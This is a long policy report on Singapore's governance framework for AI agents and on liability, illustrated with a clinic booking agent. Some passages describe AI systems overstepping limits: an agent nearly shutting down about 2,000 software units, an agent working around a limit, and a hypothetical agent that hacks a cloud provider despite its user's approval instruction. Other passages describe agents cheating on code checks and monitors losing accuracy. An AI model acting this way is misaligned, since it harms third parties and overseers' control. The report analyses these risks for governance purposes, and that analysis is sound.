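At a rate of 0.4%, the company with 100,000 daily actions would see about 400 wrongly blocked actions a day. The check returns each blocked action to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task, so most false alarms lead to a retry instead of taking up five minutes of a reviewer's time. The check also blocks actions before they run. Anthropic reports that it stopped an agent from shutting down processes across about 2,000 units of running software, which a reviewer reading the log afterwards could not have prevented.

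The check has since improved. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks testing it with synthetic attacks and withheld some of them from Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate across the shared and withheld attacks fell from 12% to 7%. It caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, which shows that improving a monitor can also create new gaps.

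Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Based on a model's grading, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check included a severe action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so differences in the work may explain part of the gap.

OpenAI's monitor follows a whole run instead of judging each action separately. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents with the new safeguards and reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. It also reports that everything they missed was low severity. OpenAI gives no miss or false-alarm rate, and says it is still reducing unnecessary interruptions.

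### Controlling changes

A deployer can undo much of this work by changing the agent. Version 1.5 adds advice on change control because small modifications to a complex system can have large effects elsewhere. IMDA recommends defining in advance which events trigger a review.

| Trigger | IMDA's examples | What it might be in the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | A model update or a modified tool | The vendor moves the agent to a newer model |
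| Environmental | A shift in the domain or business context | The clinic opens a second branch |
| Performance | Anomalous behaviour or declining performance | Wrong dates rise from one booking in 100 to three |
| Regulatory | New compliance requirements | A new rule limits how long the clinic may keep messages |

Only the technical changes are clearly made by the people who run the agent. The clinic's agent could become unsuitable without anyone changing its software, for example if it was built for a clinic where every doctor works at the same address and that stops being true.

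IMDA sorts changes into three grades. *Minor changes*, such as refinements to a prompt, may get a lighter review. *Material changes*, such as a model update or a change to the agent's autonomy, may require a full governance review. *Critical changes*, which affect high-stakes decisions, may require an immediate new risk assessment. IMDA does not say whether a critical change may go live before that assessment is complete, but waiting for the result avoids exposing people to a risk the deployer has not yet assessed.

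Treating prompt changes as minor is questionable. In Vaid's experiments, a single sentence about which code the system accepts sharply increased cheating. A reviewer could easily have classed that sentence as a refinement. The clinic could grade changes by what they might affect and repeat its standard tests even for small edits, since automated tests take little effort to run.

A model update should get the full review because the earlier tests measured the old model, and the new one may follow the same instructions differently. For example, when a patient asks for "Friday", the old model might have asked which Friday, while the new one books the nearest. The new model may be better on average and still fail at a task the old one handled well. A more persistent model may also try to get around a limit that stopped its predecessor, as OpenAI's did.

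A change can also weaken the monitor. Naagarajan and Streif tested a monitor that compares the text of a run with the text of successful ones. When they changed only the model that played the customer, the monitor's score fell from 0.805 to 0.547, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Deployers should therefore retest their monitors along with the agent, including when the people or systems the agent talks to change.

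If the clinic buys its agent, the vendor may update the model without warning. The clinic can ask for advance notice and the right to keep the old version until it has finished testing the new one. It should also save the model version, instructions and tool settings together, so that it can return to a complete setup that worked. IMDA recommends version control at this stage of an agent's life cycle.

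Releasing the update to a few users first helps, but small samples can be misleading here too. If the old model failed on 1% of tasks and the new one fails on 2%, the clinic should expect six failures in 300 tasks instead of three. But the old model would produce six or more failures about 8% of the time by chance. In 1,000 tasks, the clinic should expect 20 failures instead of 10, and the old model would produce 20 or more less than 1% of the time. A clinic that handles few tasks may need weeks to notice that an update has doubled its error rate.

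Some changes cannot wait for a full review. If a vendor releases an urgent security fix, the clinic stays exposed to the flaw until it installs the fix, but installing it immediately means running an untested agent. The clinic could remove the agent's permission to change bookings until testing is finished. Patients would wait longer for a receptionist, but neither the old flaw nor a new fault could alter the calendar.

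## What end users are told, taught and asked to do

Deployers carry out most of the safeguards described so far. The framework's fourth dimension concerns the people who deal with the agent, such as the patient who texts the clinic and the receptionist who hands part of her job to the software. IMDA holds that human accountability extends to them too, and that deployers should give them enough information to use agents responsibly.

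### Two kinds of end user

IMDA distinguishes people who *interact* with an agent from people who *integrate* one into their own work. The clinic's patients interact with an agent that acts for the clinic. Most users of this kind are outside the organisation, but they also include employees who ask an HR agent about leave. A programmer with a coding assistant integrates an agent, because it acts on the programmer's behalf. IMDA recommends transparency for both groups, and also education and training for those who integrate agents into their work.

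| What the deployer can provide | To whom | What it might be in the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that they are dealing with an agent | Both groups | The first text says that an AI agent is replying |
| The agent's range of actions and decisions | Both | It can book, move and cancel appointments but cannot give medical advice |
| How the organisation collects, stores and uses data, with consent where necessary | Both | How long the clinic keeps messages and who can read them |
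| The user's own responsibilities | Both | Check the date in the confirmation |
| A human contact for faults and disputed decisions | Both | The front-desk manager's number |
| When to use an agent, when not to, and how to instruct it | Employees | Never give the agent confidential medical notes |
| Common failures, with refreshers | Employees | The agent may get stuck retrying a failed booking |
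| Practice in the core skills of the job | Employees | Taking bookings by hand |

Most of this guidance dates from version 1.0, in which IMDA advised deployers to tell users upfront that they are dealing with an agent. Version 1.5 specifies that the notice should appear in the interface, at the point of interaction, and not only in separate documentation. A patient who texts a clinic at night, for example, is unlikely to read its terms of service first.

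Version 1.5 also suggests that deployers let users set their own approval limits, where appropriate, on top of the organisation's. For example, a patient might tell the clinic's agent never to move an appointment without asking her. Version 1.5 adds a way for employees to report an agent's wrong actions so that the deployer can improve the process.

A contact is useful only if that person can fix the problem. A patient who reaches a second agent, or a receptionist who cannot restore a lost slot, can complain but gets no remedy. IMDA does not say how quickly the contact should respond, so the clinic would have to set its own deadline.

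### Workday's factsheets

Workday, which sells software for managing staff, money and AI agents, uses several agents in its own HR department. One helps screen job candidates, and another schedules interviews and orientation sessions. Whenever a user uses an agent, for instance in Slack or Microsoft Teams, the interface shows that the tool runs on AI and supports only certain actions.

Workday also gives users factsheets. According to these, an agent can review candidates against job requirements, summarise talent profiles, send interview reminders and collect feedback afterwards. It cannot make decisions about hiring, promotion or succession, or initiate changes to a worker's records. The list of what it can't do is probably more useful, because a recruiter can see from it which decisions remain hers. The agent's permissions, not the factsheet, have to enforce these limits, and the case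 study does not describe those permissions.

In sensitive workflows, the agent also explains its recommendations, including the data it considered, the main factors and any uncertainties. The recruiter can check this explanation, but it can leave out the real cause of the agent's output.

IMDA's two groups leave out some people whom agents affect, such as an applicant who may never exchange a message with the agent that screens her CV, or the person whom another user's agent removed from the gym waitlist. These people may have more at stake than the user, but this part of the framework offers them little. IMDA, CSA and GovTech came closer to addressing this in a consumer advisory on 6 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Thinking of using a personal AI agent?* (2026) reports that they advised people to say when an agent has prepared or sent a message, and to consider whether friends and colleagues would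 be comfortable with an agent reading their information.

### Who should double-check the agent

IMDA's example of a user's responsibility is double-checking all the information an agent provides. One objection is that this moves the checking to the people least able to do it. A patient booking through a clinic's agent, for example, cannot see the clinic's calendar or the agent's instructions and logs. If 1,000 patients a week each phoned for two minutes to confirm a booking, the calls would take about 33 hours, and a receptionist would have to answer them all. Patients who are ill or struggle with the language are the least likely to phone and may suffer most from a mistake. Few participants in the *Are You Sure?* experiment noticed that their agent was compromised.

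Issuing a warning also takes almost no effort, so a deployer may be tempted to do that instead of fixing the agent. Some readers already take this part of the framework as a statement about users' responsibility. The law firm DWT's *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks* (2026) explains the advice to inform users by saying that end users, "not just developers", bear responsibility for trustworthy deployment.

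Deployers remain accountable under the framework. In version 1.5, IMDA says users should receive enough information "to hold the organisation accountable", as well as information about their own duties. On this reading, a patient, for example, should learn what an agent is allowed to do partly so that she can complain if it does something else.

This does more to assign blame than to address harm. Accountability helps the patient only after she has missed her appointment, and then only if she notices the mistake, knows whom to contact and can show what the agent told her. The clinic can help by sending her a copy of the conversation. It can also ask her to check only what she knows better than it does, such as whether she asked for Thursday. The clinic's software can easily compare every confirmation with the calendar.

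People who run their own agents have more control, and Singapore's agencies expect more of them. According to AsiaOne, the November advisory states that users remain responsible for their agents' actions and may be liable, depending on the circumstances. It recommends starting with read-only access, approving actions one at a time instead of choosing "always allow", and monitoring the agent while it browses. This is sound advice for a single purchase, but over a whole day it would produce a stream of approval requests that people stop reading, and users who have to watch an agent browse may save little time by using one.

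### Ant International's plain-language workflows

An employer can require its staff to attend training, which a clinic cannot do with its patients. The employer can also design tools that help staff understand an agent's work. Ant International, a payments and financial technology company, has been trialling the High-Order Program (HOP) framework, in which employees define an agent's workflow without writing code.

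An employee describes the goal in plain language. The company's agent builder turns this into a HopSpec, a text document that sets out each step and the constraints on the agent. Compliance officers and other specialists can read and edit it. If the task has no established procedure, the builder proposes approaches with a confidence score for each. Once the employee confirms the document, the builder converts it into code that the company can run repeatedly.

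Ant's example is a *reverse shell* attack, in which malicious code makes a victim's computer connect out to the attacker. The connection can look normal, so the employee may have no fixed procedure for finding it. She can start by asking whether any outgoing connections look suspicious. The builder then drafts a procedure that checks file names, file locations and destination addresses, and she revises it before confirming.

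Every workflow also checks its own output, for example by trying to reconstruct the original task from the answer or by comparing the answer with those of other language models. If a check fails, the agent tries again and the user receives a notice. After a set number of failures, the run ends.

The method uses the employee's judgment before the agent acts, when it can do the most good. It also lets the software control the sequence of steps, which is firmer than an instruction in a prompt. But the employee confirms the text and not the code, so she may miss an error in the translation. Plain language removes the need to program, but she still has to understand the work and know enough about attacks to notice when the draft omits an important sign. The case study gives no error rates to show how well employees manage this.

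### Lost skills and the study IMDA cites

Both versions of the framework warn that agents may take over the entry-level work that new staff learn from, and that people could lose basic operational knowledge, which IMDA calls *tradecraft*. Version 1.5 adds that this could disrupt business continuity, because staff may no longer know how to carry out critical processes when an agent fails. IMDA advises organisations to identify the core capabilities of each job and give people enough training and practice to maintain those capabilities.

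The warning applies to both experienced and new staff. A receptionist who has managed a full calendar for years may forget how, and a new one may never learn. Either way, the clinic has one fewer person who can take over if the agent fails or tell when it is wrong.

Version 1.5 cites *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) as an example of a study of skill degradation. The study followed 5,172 customer support workers at a large software company as they gained access to an AI assistant, which suggested replies that they could use, edit or ignore. With the assistant, they resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced workers gained about 30%, and workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience without it.

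Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested for skill loss directly, using occasional outages of the assistant that lasted minutes or hours. During these outages, workers handled chats 15% to 25% faster than they had before they got the assistant. If they had come to depend on it, they should have been slower. The gain was small in outages one month after workers began using the assistant, and larger after three months. It appeared among workers who had followed the suggestions closely, but not among those who had often ignored them. This pattern suggests that the workers had learned from the assistant.

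The study therefore does not support IMDA's claim, and its most relevant result is tentative evidence against it. The evidence is tentative because outages were rare, the chats during them may have been different, and the researchers could measure only how long each chat took, not whether it solved the problem. The assistant also left the worker in charge of every conversation, whereas an agent that handles the whole conversation would give a new employee much less to learn from.

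The most skilled workers had slightly lower-quality conversations while they had the assistant, which does not show that they had lost a skill. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline among the best customer service workers at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. Those workers used the assistant less than others and were more sceptical of it. They also spent more time away from each chat, which suggests that the tool had disrupted their routine.

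### Newer evidence from medicine

Better evidence for IMDA's concern comes from colonoscopy, where some doctors use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared 795 procedures from the three months before the AI tool arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell by six percentage points.

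Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% |
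| Norway, 6 experienced (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in the less experienced Norwegian doctors' skill since the start, after adjusting for changes in the doctors' patients. The unadjusted results suggested that these doctors had kept some of their improvement. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, which makes the adjusted result less certain.

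For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI period were 0.93 times the earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The Norwegian doctors could therefore have lost a little skill, but probably less than the Polish estimate. Neither study randomly assigned the order of the phases, so a change in patients or season could explain part of either result. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of both studies, told Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

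### Newer evidence from programming and office work

Research on programming mostly concerns people who are learning something new. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 52 developers, half of whom used an AI assistant for a coding task. They averaged 50% on a quiz about the task, compared with 67% for the others, and did especially badly on questions about finding errors, as Lenharo reports. A person who oversees a coding agent needs that skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the assistant did not save a significant amount of time.

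*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who had AI help to 26 who had none. Immediately after the session, 48% of the AI group and 85% of the others could accurately recall a line of code they had submitted. In a later test, 41% of the AI group and 4% of the others could not recall any line. Someone who cannot remember any of their code will probably struggle to repair it, although remembering a line is not the same as being able to program.

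In *The skill was in the tool, not the person*, Neely (2026) summarises a randomised trial of 487 management consultants. Those with ChatGPT and some training did better than a control group on three data science tasks outside their expertise. When the researchers tested them without ChatGPT, they found no evidence that the consultants had acquired the skill. An employer who judged them by their assisted work would have overestimated what they could do during an outage.

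How people use the tool seems to matter a great deal. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary school pupils learning mathematics. Those who practised with an unrestricted chatbot later scored 17% worse in an exam than pupils who had practised without AI. An AI tutor designed to make pupils work through the problem did not lower exam scores, and it improved practice scores by 127%.

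*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also cites a trial of 211 people in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later unassisted test by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains without it. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so stronger learners may simply have asked for more explanations.

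These trials lasted hours or weeks, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such results do not by themselves establish durable skill loss. The results better support IMDA's worry that new staff never learn skills than the idea that experienced staff forget them. It is also uncertain how many new staff are affected. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, points to research finding that hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT's release, after US interest rates had started to rise.

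### Keeping a manual fallback

The closest evidence on business continuity predates generative AI. A group of accountants had used an automated system for more than a decade when their employer removed it. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who published a study of them in 2018, told Lenharo that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Their software followed fixed procedures, but an organisation that loses its agent after ten years could also find that its staff have forgotten how to do routine work.

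IMDA does not say how much practice is enough, and Mori says skill loss has no established solution. The clinic could have each of its four receptionists take bookings by hand for half a day a month, so it would lose two working days of the agent's help. It should record how long each booking takes and how many dates are wrong, because work done with the agent reveals little about what staff can do without it. New receptionists could start with several weeks of manual bookings. If they later use the agent, they could try to resolve difficult clashes before seeing its solution. This would give them practice and might also help the clinic find the agent's mistakes.

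## Who is responsible, and what makes the guidance binding

Someone at the clinic has to schedule those manual bookings, read the results and act if they get worse. IMDA holds that organisations and people remain accountable for what agents do, but warns that accountability can become diffuse. An agent chooses some of its own steps, and several teams and companies may have shaped how it chooses. IMDA therefore advises deployers to allocate responsibility among their own staff and between themselves and their suppliers.

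### Dividing the work inside an organisation

IMDA illustrates the internal division with four groups.

| Group | Main responsibilities | What it might be in the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| **Key decision makers**, such as directors and department heads | Set goals, permitted uses, limits on data access and procedures for escalating problems | The owner decides that the agent may move bookings but never open medical notes |
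| **Product teams**, such as designers and engineers | Specify, build, test and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it | A developer tests the agent and releases it in stages |
| **Cybersecurity teams** | Set baseline protections, model threats and stage attacks | An IT contractor tries to make the agent leak the patient list |
| **Users** | Use the agent responsibly, attend training, follow policies and report faults | A receptionist reports a wrong date |

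In a small clinic, one person may belong to three of these groups and end up approving her own work. In a large organisation, product teams define an agent's features and cybersecurity teams define its baseline protections, so each may assume that the other has stopped the agent from exporting the patient list. Naming one person as responsible for each control prevents this.

PwC Singapore, part of an international professional services network, divided the work for a system that drafts sections of internal reports. A user chooses the sections, and three agents, working mostly in sequence, retrieve source material and write a draft in seconds. They follow templates that PwC updates when regulations or markets change. PwC allocates responsibility as follows:

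- The *use case owner* confirms that the system meets a real business need and remains accountable for its responsible use, including human oversight.
- The *Technology Risk Management Team* helps assess the risks and advises on controls, access rights and data sources.
- The *AI Factory*, PwC Singapore's development team, builds and maintains the system, watches for changes to the model and manages updates.
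- *End users and subject specialists* check each draft for accuracy, completeness and method before anyone relies on it.

Naming an owner is probably the most useful part, because the owner cannot pass the decision to the risk team by asking for its advice. But a single error can involve several people. If a report cites a repealed rule, the template may have been out of date, the agents may have retrieved the wrong document, and the reviewer missed the error. The reviewer is the easiest to blame because they approved the draft last, even if the agents produce drafts faster than anyone can check them. PwC does not report how many errors its reviewers catch. Its agents only write drafts, so the case does not show how well this division of responsibility would work for an agent that acts before anyone reviews its work.

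### The chain of suppliers

Among companies other than the deployer, version 1.5 distinguishes *platform providers*, which supply the software for building agents, from *system providers*, which build the agents. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper based on meetings with a group of legal experts, sets out what each company in the chain controls and what it might get wrong.

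| Company | What it controls | A possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training, data and safety tests | Content filters that are too weak |
| Tool provider | How a tool works and who may use it | An MCP server that grants too much access |
| Platform provider | The platform's security and terms of use | An agent that does not match its builder's selections |
| System provider | The agent's instructions, tools and approval features | A flaw in the design |
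| Deployer | The agent's use, permissions and human oversight | Using it for the wrong task or failing to monitor it |

The split is sensible because the system provider knows whether it is building an appointment agent or a trading agent, while the platform provider may not. One company can also have several roles. If the clinic builds its own agent on a platform, it is both system provider and deployer, so it cannot blame a vendor for the agent's design.

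The model developer has the most control over a model's basic behaviour but knows little about how others will use it. The clinic can't retrain the model, though it knows that Thursday's list includes an urgent patient. Some of the experts therefore expected developers to handle general risks, such as hallucination, and deployers to handle risks specific to their own use. Others wanted developers to do more because they control the model. Better disclosure would help under either view. For example, if a developer reports that its model sometimes ignores instructions to ask for confirmation, the clinic can enforce confirmation in software.

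### Contracts and vendors that disclose little

IMDA advises deployers to clarify each side's obligations in their contracts with vendors, particularly on security, performance and data protection. If the contract leaves gaps, the deployer should reconsider whether the use still fits its risk tolerance. A promise that an agent will be "reliable" would be hard to enforce, so a clinic that uses an agent to book appointments would do better to agree on a measurable limit, such as no more than one wrong date in 1,000 bookings, and a remedy if the vendor exceeds it.

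Hogan Lovells' *IMDA discussion paper explores legal responsibility for AI agents* advises companies to make sure their contracts with AI providers also cover unexpected agent behaviour. Because the parties can't list every such behaviour in advance, they can allocate costs by type of loss. For example, the provider could agree to pay for notifying patients after a data leak, whatever the agent did to cause it.

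A deployer can also make agreements with the businesses its agent deals with. In one of the discussion paper's examples, an agent buys goods for a company and people review the purchases once a week. The company could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week. This would make otherwise irreversible purchases reversible, but only with sellers who agree.

A deployer that uses an outside vendor's agent may not know what information the agent relies on, what it infers from conversations or how the vendor stores the data. IMDA recommends that deployers require vendors to disclose these things and ask for technical features such as access logs and keys that grant only narrow access. The logs are more useful than the disclosures because they let the deployer check some of what the vendor has told it. If the vendor provides too little, a large deployer could build its own agent. A small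 clinic may have to accept the vendor's standard terms, but it can usually still decide which data to share.

### Which laws may apply

Accountability under the framework is different from legal liability. The framework creates no penalty for a deployer that ignores it and gives an injured person no right to compensation. Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation In Singapore And Hong Kong* (2026) describes Singapore as regulating AI through existing laws and voluntary frameworks, without a comprehensive AI statute. An AI agent is not a legal person, so a claimant has to find a person or company to hold liable.

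Suppose the clinic's agent cancels an urgent appointment and texts the patient's diagnosis to a stranger. The patient's condition gets worse before anyone notices. Several areas of law could apply.

The Personal Data Protection Act covers the clinic's use of personal data, whether a receptionist or an AI agent sends the text message. In an October 2025 parliamentary reply, MDDI (2025) named the Act among the broad laws that already cover many AI risks.

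**Contract.** The patient could sue the clinic if it broke a term of its contract with her. The doctrine of *privity* would generally prevent her from enforcing the clinic's contract with its vendor, because she is not a party to it.

To succeed in a negligence claim, the patient would have to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss that was not too remote. A clinic normally owes its patients this duty, but it is much less certain that a model developer owes it to a patient it has never dealt with. A court could consider the framework when deciding what precautions were reasonable, but the framework does not set the legal standard. When a member of parliament asked in August what standard of care applies to deployers, MDDI (2026) described the governance and controls that the framework recommends but did not state a legal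 test.

**Consumer law.** A vendor may try to avoid liability by warning that its agent can behave unexpectedly. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 and the Consumer Protection (Fair Trading) Act 2003 limit such disclaimers in some cases, and Hogan Lovells warns that very broad ones may not survive a challenge. Product liability would help the patient more because it does not require proof of fault, but Singapore applies it only to narrow categories of goods and not to losses caused by AI.

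An agent's unexpected behaviour does not automatically excuse the people responsible for it. Negligence generally requires that the type of harm was foreseeable, even if the exact way it happened was not. For example, if a clinic's agent wrongly cancels a patient's appointment, the clinic need not have foreseen why the agent would do so, as long as it could have foreseen that a wrong cancellation might delay treatment.

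Most of the legal experts thought existing law could deal with many cases, but they expected claimants to have serious difficulty proving their claims. The patient would need to find out whether the model, the instructions, the calendar or a receptionist caused the cancellation, and the clinic and its vendor would hold most of the evidence. The group included academics, private lawyers, officials and staff of companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, which might have to pay such claims, but its published list of members includes no consumer organisation.

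### When everyone may have taken reasonable care

The experts also worked through an invented case. Alice has a personal assistant agent from company Y and has told it to ask her before any high-impact action. She asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Her details are in a document held by a cloud provider, Z, whose service is down for maintenance.

The agent hacks into Z's servers to get the document. This prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers have their identities stolen. According to the agent's written reasoning, it recognised the action as high-impact but expected Alice to be asleep and thought the class might soon be full.

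Z and its customers would struggle to win a negligence claim. Alice had given a sensible instruction, Y had warned that its agent might act unexpectedly, and Z had standard security. A court might also hesitate to find that Y owed Z a duty, because Y could then owe one to everyone on the internet. The law requires the type of harm to be foreseeable, and hacking is arguably too remote from booking a class. Some of the experts replied that companies know agents behave unpredictably and accept this risk when they release them, but a general expectation that something may go wrong is probably too vague to meet the requirement.

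Y's best defence is that it took reasonable precautions, but IMDA's advice could weaken that defence. Alice's instruction was only a prompt-layer control. If Y could have blocked such actions with a rule in its software, Z could argue that reasonable care required Y to do so.

The group also considered *strict liability*, under which a company pays for harm its agent causes even if the company was not at fault. One company could compensate victims immediately and then recover shares from the others, so victims would not have to trace the fault. Opponents feared that unlimited claims would keep firms out of the market and that users would become careless. They also objected that the rule treats careful and careless companies alike. This last objection is weaker than it looks, because a company that pays for every failure saves money by preventing them.

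The fear of unlimited claims is more serious, because one agent's mistake can spread across many systems. Possible compromises include capping damages or limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or sales to consumers, but the group did not choose among them.

### Contracts made by machines

A different problem arises when an agent makes a bad deal. The closest Singapore precedent in the discussion paper is *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which concerned automated trading programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and failed to update some security credentials, so its software could no longer receive outside market prices. B2C2's program then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate.

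Quoine argued that the trades should be reversed under the doctrine of *unilateral mistake*, under which a contract may fail if one side makes a mistake and the other side knows about it. Because a program has no knowledge in the legal sense, the court considered what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program. He did not know of the mistake, so the court let the trades stand. The dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader who saw the trades would have recognised a serious error.

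The majority's test suits programs that follow fixed rules, because the programmer has in effect decided in advance how they will respond, but it is much harder to apply to an agent built on a language model. Suppose a supplier's system offers a $5,000 ultrasound scanner for $50 by mistake, and the clinic's purchasing agent accepts overnight. Nobody wrote a rule for this purchase, so the programmer's knowledge has little bearing on it. If the court considered only that knowledge, the clinic might keep the scanner even though its agent had recorded that the price was obviously wrong.

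Under the dissenting judge's test, the supplier would probably win, since any reasonable buyer would suspect an error at that price. The test is less helpful at $3,500, which could be a mistake or a discount, and businesses would be less sure which automated deals will stand. The court in *Quoine* did not decide how to treat agents that choose their own actions, or how to establish an agent's "knowledge" outside the doctrine of mistake. Until a court or parliament settles this, a business can at least agree with its regular suppliers on how to cancel obvious errors.

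### Firmer expectations for financial firms

Financial firms face more specific expectations. MAS, Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

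Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the main expectations. Firms should oversee AI risks with clear accountability, manage them throughout a system's life, and manage the risks of third-party AI, all in proportion to the risk. The expectation about third parties matters most for agents that firms buy. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that a firm is accountable for the AI used in its services even if another company developed or operates it.

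MAS guidelines are not law, and breaching them is not an offence. But MAS supervises these firms and can consider how well they follow its guidelines when it assesses their risk. A bank therefore has a stronger reason to follow MAS guidelines than the clinic has to follow IMDA's framework.

The expectations on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and capabilities apply from 7 October 2028. A bank that launches an agent in December 2026 could run it for 22 months before the second set applies.

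The guidelines may also need more detail on agents. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful. SAFR, the proposed framework for checking agents' actions before they run, could inform that guidance.

Officials are already cautious about agents that handle money. AsiaOne's *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief* (2026) reports that MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, advised consumers on 19 November not to give agents their financial account login details, because safeguards are still insufficient. Two days earlier, Chia's predecessor Ravi Menon had questioned why an agent should have looser limits than an experienced portfolio manager (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). Alvin Tan, a minister of state, also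 wanted guardrails but said they should be proportionate to the risk.

### What ministers have told Parliament

MPs have repeatedly asked whether the framework will become binding. In May 2026, Sylvia Lim asked what would trigger a change to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) replied that uses and safeguards were still evolving, and named no trigger. It added that organisations "should not allow high stakes or irreversible actions" without human review. This is stricter than the framework, which lists such actions as possible checkpoints and describes some agents that work without approval. A deployer that wants to follow government advice closely should probably use the stricter version.

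A day later, MDDI (2026) told another MP that courts could apply tort and contract law to harm from language models. It was still studying whether there were gaps in accountability that might need new laws.

In July, MDDI (2026) gave the fullest account of when the government would regulate. The decision depends on how organisations deploy the technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. The government will act where those measures are inadequate and it can design a suitable response. MDDI's example was a law against digitally manipulated content about election candidates. This suggests that Singapore is more likely to pass narrow laws against particular harms than to make the whole framework compulsory. However, the criteria include no measurable threshold, so an outsider cannot tell how close agents are to meeting the conditions for regulation.

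The subject came up again on 6 and 7 October, after an AI agent broke into an Australian health database. Tan (2026) reports the ministers' answers in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; safeguards under review*. Josephine Teo wrote that no Singapore agency had received a report of a cyberattack on its systems by an unsupervised agent.

The next day, Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How said that existing guidelines and regulations, including incident-reporting frameworks, apply to agents, and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them. He said regulators already work with operators of critical services on safeguards, some of them mandatory. He urged private companies to "take appropriate care and responsibility". Companies outside the regulated sectors, such as online shops, therefore have only general law and voluntary advice to follow. The government made no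 firmer commitment in November's debate on a registry of agents.

### Binding duties in the EU and Britain

The EU and Britain have more binding rules, though few target agents specifically. The EU's AI Act applies to agents in broadly the same way as to other AI systems, according to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*. It sets requirements for high-risk systems and transparency duties for systems that interact with people. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU proposed changes that could delay their enforcement.

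Under British data protection law, an organisation that makes a significant decision about someone entirely by automated means must tell her about it and allow her to respond, contest it and obtain human intervention, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. For example, a job applicant rejected by software alone could require a person to look at her case. IMDA's framework recommends a human contact for disputed decisions but gives the applicant no right to one. Britain's competition authority issued guidance in March 2026 that the same consumer law applies whether a business uses human or AI agents, according to SCL's *When AI Acts*. This is close to Singapore's position that existing laws still apply.

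The EU has made less progress on helping victims prove their claims. It withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in October 2025, according to Legal 500. The directive would have made it easier for claimants to get evidence and, in some cases, would have had courts presume that a breach of duty caused the harm. EU countries still have to adopt new product liability rules by 9 December 2026. These rules cover defective AI systems placed on the market after that date, so they mainly help people harmed by a defective product, not by a deployer's poor supervision. In Britain, a group of legal experts published a statement on liability for AI harms in July 2026, but Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* notes that the statement too is non-binding.

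### Voluntary guidance or enforceable duties

Voluntary guidance has the advantage of speed. IMDA revised the framework within four months, while MAS's guidelines will take full effect almost three years after the consultation began, partly because MAS is giving firms time to prepare.

Speed matters because the technical methods are immature. MDDI (2026) told Parliament in February that testing standards and technical solutions for AI risks were still developing. A law that required today's best defence might force companies to keep it after attackers had learned to defeat it, as they did with most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. Flexible guidance also lets a clinic and a bank take different precautions. ASIFMA (2026), which represents financial firms in Asia, supported MAS's emphasis on proportionality, although its members also benefit from lighter rules. MDDI added in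 its July reply that guidelines give regulators useful feedback before they make policy.

One argument for enforceable duties is that patients bear the harm, so a clinic may accept more risk than they would. A clinic that pays for testing and human review may also lose business to a cheaper competitor that skips both. Nobody has to report whether they follow the framework, so the government may not learn that voluntary guidance has failed until people are hurt. Existing law offers only partial protection, because a patient with a modest loss is unlikely to pay for a complex lawsuit against several companies.

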